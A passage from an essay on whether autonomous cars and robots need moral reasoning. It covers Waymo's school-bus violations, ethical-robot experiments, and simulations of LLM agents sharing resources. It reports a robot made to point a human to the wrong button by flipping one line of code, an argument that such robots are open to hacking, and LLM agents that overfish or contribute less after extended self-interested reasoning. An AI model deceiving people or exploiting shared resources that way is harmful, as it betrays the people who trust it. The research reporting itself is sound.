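The case does show that a person's answer shouldn't always outweigh what the car can see. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the signals are active, and the assistant is right 99 times in 100. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active are 9 × 0.01 to 1 × 0.99, or 1 to 11. That leaves a chance of about 8% that children are crossing under the protection of the signals, which is far too high when the alternative is to wait a minute. If a second assistant independently said "No" as well, the chance would fall to about 1 in 1,100. (Two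 people who look at the same poor picture may make the same mistake, however.)

A designer can also do this arithmetic beforehand. The resulting rule might be that the car stays put while its own cameras show an extended arm, unless somebody at the scene waves it on. A car would then occasionally wait behind a bus whose broken arm is stuck out.

### The recall and what followed

The January incident was one of many. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that NHTSA, the road safety regulator, began a preliminary investigation in October 2025. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update their software so that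 they would slow down and stay stopped. Waymo said it had finished installing the update by mid-November.

By the time the NTSB opened its own investigation, Waymo had received at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In November, the school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, but a district spokesperson said Waymo refused. Stopping during those hours would have been the kind of limit on context that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend. Waymo would have lost some morning and afternoon business, and the cars wouldn't have needed to recognise anything.

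Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters a week, had hit nobody in these events, and do better around school buses than human drivers. At 2,000 encounters a week over about 20 weeks of the school year, 30 violations would be fewer than one per 1,000 encounters. This may understate how often the cars fail to stop when they should, because an encounter may include a bus that is just driving along, and some violations probably went unrecorded. Waymo also pointed out that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year. To compare the two, we would need to know how often each kind of driver met a bus with its signals on.

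On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy had worked. It said most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported that the update was complete. A remedy for this defect should have left few incidents, though the update may still have made some difference, since nearly a year had passed and Waymo may have been running more cars. NHTSA has not yet determined the causes. If some of the later cases resemble the one in January, better bus recognition might not have prevented them, because in that case the car drove on after a person told it that the signals were off.

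Zheng and colleagues use the term "known unknowns" for hazards whose form designers know in advance but whose timing they can't know. A stopped school bus is a very familiar example. Everyone agreed on the rule, but Waymo's cars kept breaking it after the company issued a fix. This is a mixed result for premise 5, because the designers had no trouble with the moral thinking but failed to get the cars to recognise when the rule applied.

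### Moral judgement that is fast and trained

A third possibility, besides written verdicts and deliberation on the road, is intuition, which people use to make many moral judgements almost instantly. In Jonathan Haidt's model, a situation triggers an intuition, the intuition produces a judgement, and reasoning comes afterwards, mainly to justify the judgement to others. A person's own reasoning rarely changes the judgement, but other people's example and arguments can change that person's intuitions over time.

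Kuipers bases his design for robots on this model. He suggests that a robot could use how closely a scene matches a pattern such as harm as a reward signal, and learn by trial which responses make things better. Slow reflection still matters, but most of it happens between people over years, and its results are "compiled" into rules that fire quickly. The robot thus benefits from deliberation it would not have time for on the street.

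A robot whose training stops before release is reactive in the sense used here, even though nobody has written down its verdicts. The designers choose the examples and the training method, and the robot generalizes from the examples to situations that nobody listed. If this works, it avoids much of the trouble with exceptions.

Kuipers's example of a child who runs out in front of a car shows how training might help. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whom the car should protect at that point, because no answer is right by then. The car should already have been driving slowly, and visibly so, wherever there were signs of pedestrians. Designers can write a rule that makes the car slow down for a crossing guard or at the hour when school starts. A trained car might also slow down for a football rolling out of a gateway, or for another sign the designers forgot.

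The robot first has to understand what it sees. Kuipers asks whether a picture shows an older boy stealing a younger one's lunch money or something innocent. Computer vision couldn't tell in 2016, but he expected substantial progress within a decade. Programs that describe pictures in words have since improved greatly. But tests of driving models by Theodoridis and colleagues showed that description isn't enough. Engineers also have to train the step from seeing to acting, which those researchers managed for a simple response, braking.

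Sharkey doubts that either programming or training will make robots good. She found few attempts at training. In one, by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, a program learned from stories how people behave at a pharmacy. It earned rewards for following the usual steps and penalties for skipping them, which taught it to buy a drug instead of stealing it. The program handled only one situation, chosen by its makers, and Sharkey found the other systems similarly narrow. Her survey is from 2017, before today's language models, which can discuss moral questions about almost any situation. Narrowness is therefore a weaker objection now, though a program that answers moral questions well may still behave badly when it acts in the physical world.

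Another of Sharkey's arguments doesn't depend on the state of technology. She draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the way mammals care for their young and feel distress when others suffer. A robot feels neither pain nor guilt, so Sharkey asks how it could reflect on the harm it does and change. If we care only about safety, a robot that behaves well doesn't need feelings, but her question matters once it has made a mistake. A driver who has frightened a child will probably be more careful the next day, while a fleet with a fixed program will repeat the mistake in every car until an engineer notices and retrains it.

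Sharkey would therefore keep robots out of roles that call for moral competence, which she thinks is needed in situations that are ambiguous, depend on social context and have no single correct answer. Even a robot bartender might need it, since it would have to decide whom to stop serving. She would call preventing a fall into a hole a matter of safety rather than ethics. On her view, premise 5 can hold for a machine whose job raises only questions with settled answers. A self-driving car's job is mostly like that, but the car sometimes has to interpret what people are doing.

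Trained judgement would also be harder to investigate after an accident. With written rules, an engineer can look up which condition was true and which rule fired, as Exponent was able to do after the Cruise crash. A trained network has no written rules to look up, so investigators might have to run it on thousands of similar scenes to find out what it had responded to. Kuipers's robot would at least explain its action. But if it works as Haidt thinks people do, it would construct the explanation afterwards, and the explanation could sound convincing without being the reason the robot acted.

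## Whether moral reasoning makes agents safer

When a rule fails, a robot that weighs everyone's interests might do better, or it might reach the same wrong answer more slowly. Engineers have built a few such robots, and computer scientists have simulated societies of similar agents. Some of these experiments vary how much the agents reason rather than whether their reasoning is moral.

### A robot that heads people off

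The best-known experiments are the rescue tests that Alan Winfield ran in 2014 with Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu. Like the robot that Bremner and colleagues describe, their wheeled robot used an internal simulation to compare its possible actions. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's own account, gives the rule by which the robot chose. In plain words, it was:

- If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, take an action that is safe for the robot.
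- Otherwise, take the action that leaves the human least unsafe.

A second robot stood in for the human and drove straight towards a hole it couldn't detect. The hole was only a marked square on the floor, and the experimenters told the rescuer where it was. When the rescuer predicted that the other robot would fall in, it left its route and drove into the other's path. In every run, the other robot's collision avoidance then turned it away from the hole.

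The rescuer deliberated morally in a very simple way, by comparing predicted outcomes and giving danger to someone else more weight than its own errand. But the rescue also needed a reactive rule, because it worked only if the endangered robot swerved. The experimenters didn't test a rescuer with a fixed rule to get in front of anyone heading for the hole, which might have done just as well. So the experiment shows that moral deliberation can prevent harm, but not that the rescuer needed it.

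The team then added another proxy human and arranged for the rescuer to notice both at about the same time. In 33 runs, it saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. That is 22 of 66 proxy humans, or a third. It had time to reach one, so a robot that picked one at random and stuck with it would probably have saved at least half.

The robot failed because it kept switching between the two proxy humans. It would start towards one, notice the other and turn. Suppose both will reach the hole in 10 seconds, and the robot needs 7 seconds to cut off either. If it drives towards one for 2 seconds and then turns round, it needs 2 seconds to get back and 7 more to reach the other. It arrives after 11 seconds, when both have fallen in.

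Winfield and his colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two people, because they thought ethicists should write it and they wanted to see how the robot would handle a balanced dilemma. The robot gave both people equal weight, so it needed a separate way to break ties, as the two identical robots at a doorway did. A rule to stay with the first choice unless the other person's danger became much greater would probably have prevented most of the 14 failures, so they are weak evidence against moral deliberation in general.

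### One changed line

Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield later developed the idea into a general design in *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016). In this design, an "ethical layer" checks a robot's intended behaviour before the robot carries it out. The layer generates alternatives, predicts the outcome of each, and scores the outcomes against a set of rules.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, then tested how easily such a robot could become harmful. They put two humanoid robots in an arena with two large buttons, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. The first robot played a human who didn't know which button was which. The second had this information and could do nothing, go to either button, or point at either button.

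For each of these five actions, the layer predicted how far the human and the robot would each end up from the wrong button. It converted each distance d into a score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

With d in metres, standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and standing a metre away from it scores almost 1. The layer then combined the two scores and enforced the best action if it scored more than 0.2 above the worst. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line that combined the scores.

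| Score the robot maximised | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| The human's score | Pointed to the right button when the human headed for the wrong one |
| Its own score | Went to the right button itself, sometimes blocking the human |
| The human's score with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the right one |

The experiment was small, and the experimenters had programmed the "human" to go wherever the robot pointed. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", but it is useful as a concrete example of a logical point. A robot that can predict what will help a person can also predict what will hurt them, so its safety depends on who controls the line of code that sets which outcome it prefers.

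In the published version, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) go further, arguing that an explicitly ethical robot is uniquely vulnerable to hackers because its behaviour is concentrated in a small number of rules. They doubt that it is wise to put ethical decision-making into driverless cars at all. As a safeguard, they consider having the robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and work without them if the check fails, but this would be acceptable only if the robot were already reasonably safe without those rules.

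The hacking argument is a less persuasive reason to prefer reactive robots. If a hacker reversed the sign of the repulsive forces in Brooks's collision avoidance, the robot would drive at people. A car with reversed braking rules is about as dangerous as a car can be. The argument is stronger for robots that advise people, because a robot that models someone's goals and has their trust can mislead them in ways that a robot with reversed reflexes can't.

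### How far a car travels while it decides

The ethical layer in the button experiment ran about once a second. If a car travelling at 20 m/s relied on a layer like this, with each cycle taking the full second, and a child stepped out just after a cycle began, the layer would not respond to her until the next cycle finished, almost two seconds after she appeared. The car would have travelled nearly 40 m by then, although it could have stopped in 25 m by braking hard at once. A robot with a slow ethical layer therefore still needs a fast reactive rule beneath it. The robots in the experiment had one, which stopped them if they came within half a metre of each other.

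Language models can be much slower. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, measured how long two OpenAI models took to answer questions about economic games. GPT-4o, which answers directly, took 1.85 seconds on average, while o1, which works through intermediate steps first, took 25.89 seconds. A car moving at 20 m/s would travel 37 m in the first time and 518 m in the second. These times give an idea of how long open-ended reasoning can take, but they are not driving times, because the models answered over a network and had no need to hurry.

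Models built for driving can reason much faster. NVIDIA reported in 2025 that its model Alpamayo-R1, which writes a short explanation of the scene before it plans, needed 99 milliseconds per decision in road tests. A car at 20 m/s travels 2 m in that time. So the objection that reasoning is too slow for driving no longer applies to all reasoning. However, the model's explanations cover what is happening on the road and how the car should respond, not whose interests should count for more.

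Moral deliberation can be a calculation rather than an argument in words. A planner that already predicts the risk to a cyclist and a passenger can multiply those risks by fixed weights in far less than a millisecond. The predictions take much longer, but a planner that does no moral reasoning needs most of them too.

Vanderelst and Winfield also discuss how to reduce the computing needed for predictions. A robot can simulate what will happen, or it can look up a stored link between an action and its usual result. Looking it up is likely to take less computing, but only simulation can be expected to work in situations the robot hasn't met before.

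### Helping others without deliberating

A robot can also take account of others' welfare without predicting anything. In *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters*, Headleand (2016) built simulated solar-powered machines called "vessels", with sensors wired almost directly to their motors. He took the idea from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, who described simple vehicles that seem to fear or love a lamp depending on how their sensors connect to their wheels.

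A vessel has to stay near a light to charge its battery, and there isn't always room for everyone. Each vessel displays its welfare as a colour, from blue when it is doing well to red when it is doing badly. Headleand compared four designs:

- The egoist steers to the nearest light and stops there.
- The hedonist does the same, but moves away when another vessel bumps into it.
- The utilitarian also senses the average welfare of all vessels nearby, including itself. A low average makes it move, and a high average makes it stay.
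- The altruist leaves itself out of the average and counts only neighbours that are doing badly.

The utilitarian averages welfare across vessels, giving a vessel d units away a weight of 1 − d/5. Suppose a fully contented vessel (welfare 1) has neighbours one unit away with nearly flat batteries (welfare −0.5 each). Its own weight is 1 and each neighbour's is 0.8, so the average is 0.33 with one such neighbour, 0.08 with two and −0.06 with three. The vessel therefore favours itself somewhat, but several needy neighbours can outweigh its own comfort.

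Headleand ran each design 200 times with one, two and three lights, always with 15 vessels of the same design. The table gives the average number that survived.

| Design | One light | Two lights | Three lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 7.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Hedonist | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| Utilitarian | 11.5 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Altruist | 4.9 | 6.3 | 7.4 |

When there was only one light, the utilitarian vessels took turns charging, without any plan to do so or awareness of it. Those in the middle moved out once they had charged, and those at the edge moved in. Headleand compares this to penguins rotating through a huddle.

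The altruists also helped others without deliberating, but so readily that they did worst of all. They left the light whenever a needy vessel came near, and many ran out of power on the way to another light. As a simple correction, Headleand suggests having a vessel ignore its neighbours while its own battery is low.

Much of the utilitarians' advantage came from moving away when bumped, a rule that in effect made room for others but involved no concern for them. With one light, this rule raised survival from 7.2 to 10.0, and sensing others' welfare added another 1.5, so the rule accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. With three lights, it accounted for half.

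These are toy simulations, and Headleand accepts that survival isn't an ideal measure of ethical behaviour. He also never mixed the designs in one simulation, and a utilitarian surrounded by egoists would probably keep giving up its place to vessels that never did the same. But the simulations do show that an agent can respond to another's need without deliberating.

### Societies that count everyone's happiness

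In *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski make the most direct argument that agents in conflict need moral reasoning. They used Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which agents move around a grid and gather sugar and spice to stay alive. Agents can also trade, lend, have children and catch diseases. They can kill a poorer member of another tribe and take some of its wealth, up to a limit.

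Kremer-Herman and Milkowski compared three kinds of society. In the first, every agent was greedy and chose whichever move gained it the most resources. In the second, the agents were just as greedy but received a basic income of one unit of sugar and one of spice at every step. In the third, the agents were utilitarian and received no income. For each possible move, they added up the happiness it would bring to everyone it most affected.

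Each society began with 250 agents and ran for up to 5,000 steps. The researchers repeated this from 200 starting points, then made conflict more likely by adding a tribe or raising the limit on loot. The table shows how many societies out of 200 died out.

| Tribes | Limit on loot | Greedy | Greedy with income | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
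| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

None of the 800 utilitarian societies in the simulation died out. Basic income worked nearly as well when conflict was low but failed when killers could take more loot. With four tribes and the lower limit on loot, however, societies with a basic income had larger populations on average than utilitarian ones, even when the researchers counted societies that died out as zero.

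Kremer-Herman and Milkowski conclude that agents need to reason ethically for themselves, but their experiment is good evidence only that, among agents that compare options, concern for others can prevent disaster. The greedy agents deliberate too, since they compare the cells they could move to and pick the most rewarding. They differ from the utilitarians mainly in whose welfare they count. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether agents have to work out, while they act, what concern for others requires.

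Testing that would have required a society of greedy agents with a fixed rule against attacking anyone. The rule would have ended combat deaths, whereas the utilitarians still killed one another, at about half the greedy societies' rate in the first steps. Some societies with the rule might still have died out from hunger or disease. But extinctions rose steeply when killing became more profitable, so the rule would probably have saved many societies.

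The utilitarian agents also had help from their designers, who decided beforehand what counts toward an agent's happiness score and left the agents only to calculate it. The score takes account of health, family, friends and wealth, and includes remorse, which lowers it after a killing.

Kremer-Herman and Milkowski also had all agents in a society follow the same principle, which they say is impractical in the real world, where agents come from different makers. They don't test how many greedy agents it would take to break a cooperative society, leaving that for later work. Moral reasoning would therefore face the same compliance problem as reactive rules.

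### Five fishermen and a lake

Language models can deliberate in ordinary words, so researchers can prompt them to consider a moral question and see what changes. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation for studying how such models share a resource. Five agents, all running the same model, fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then discuss it. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If it falls below 5 tons, the fish die out. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

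Together, the agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons each. With most models, the agents took far more, and with several they emptied the lake in the first month. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models, sustained the resource for 12 months in 53% of runs. Its agents collected an average of 66 tons each, out of a possible 120.

A reactive rule would do better if everyone followed it. Suppose each of the five agents takes a tenth of whatever is in the lake each month. Together they take half, and the other half doubles to restore the stock. Starting from a full lake, each agent gets 10 tons a month, or 120 tons over the year. The agents need no foresight, because the designer worked out the fraction beforehand.

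A greedy agent could ruin this arrangement. If four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 60, the lake is empty. The language models were vulnerable too. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, though, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. Agents that only follow a fixed rule can't persuade others, so here the ability to give reasons was an advantage. Overall, communication reduced overuse by 21%.

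Piatti and colleagues then had the agents consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. People often use this test, known as *universalization*, when they make moral judgements about shared resources. Using it made the agents' shared resource last significantly longer.

Besides raising a moral question, the prompt told the agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). That amount was the sustainable limit, which most of the agents had been calculating incorrectly. The result therefore doesn't prove that moral reasoning works, since being given the limit may also have helped. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some agents only the limit and others only the question.

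Some evidence suggests that the calculation mattered a great deal. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a study of agents with unequal power, attributes most of the GovSim failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which agents managed a shared resource better when they explicitly considered the future. Considering the future is not in itself moral reasoning, since even a selfish fisherman who thinks a year ahead has a reason not to empty the lake.

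*Theory of Scene* (2026), which tests a method for coordinating language models, uses the same lake but leaves out the universalization hint, on the grounds that the hint supplies reasoning the agents are supposed to produce themselves.

### Thinking longer and contributing less

In games where an agent gains by not cooperating, several models that reason more have cooperated worse than models that reason less. We would expect the opposite if agents failed because they reason badly.

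Li and Shirado put models in a group of four, each starting with 100 points. A player can keep the points or put them into a shared pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally among all four. This is a social dilemma because a player gets back only 50 of the 100 points it contributes, but each player ends up with 200 if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed in a single game.

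| Model family | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99 | 93 |

Two models from the same company can differ in many ways besides how much they reason. Li and Shirado therefore also had GPT-4o write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing. With 15 steps, it contributed 33% of the time instead of 96%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut its contributions by more than half.

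The content of the steps may explain this. In one example, the model clarified its objective, compared the outcomes of each choice, considered uncertainty, and checked that its choice served its own interest. These steps added reasoning about its own payoff, and the model had no instructions to consider what the other players could fairly expect of it. Claude's contributions barely fell, so extended reasoning doesn't have to make a model selfish, and how a company trains the model may matter more.

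When the game lasted ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned more than five times as much as groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their partners by contributing less, and the GPT-4o agents gradually contributed less too. Cooperation in a group can therefore decline even if only some members calculate this way.

A model that keeps its points in a single game with strangers isn't dangerous, and some people would say it is just playing the game well. The same behavior is more worrying in agents that share a road or a power supply, where small selfish gains can add up to harm.

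*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied a longer game with rewards and punishments. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, chose one of two groups, and decided how much to contribute to its group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Members of one group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing one another.

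On average, the models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens, while the reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that agents in groups that cooperated well tended to give reasons that took account of others, while agents in groups that failed tended to reason about their own gain. That fits the view that what an agent reasons about matters more than how much it reasons, but doesn't prove it, because a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice.

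*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of agents sharing an energy supply, summarises this research as showing that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation. But the models in the two public-goods experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may behave quite differently.

One comparison in the longer game points the other way. The researchers ran the reasoning model o3-mini at three levels of effort, and its contributions rose with each:

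| Reasoning effort | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 37.0 |

The agents' payoffs fell as their contributions rose, probably because they used more punishment relative to rewards at higher levels of effort. Each token an agent spends on punishment takes three from its target. If all seven had joined the group with punishments, contributed nothing and punished nobody, each would have had 40 tokens a round, three more than agents earned at the highest level of effort.
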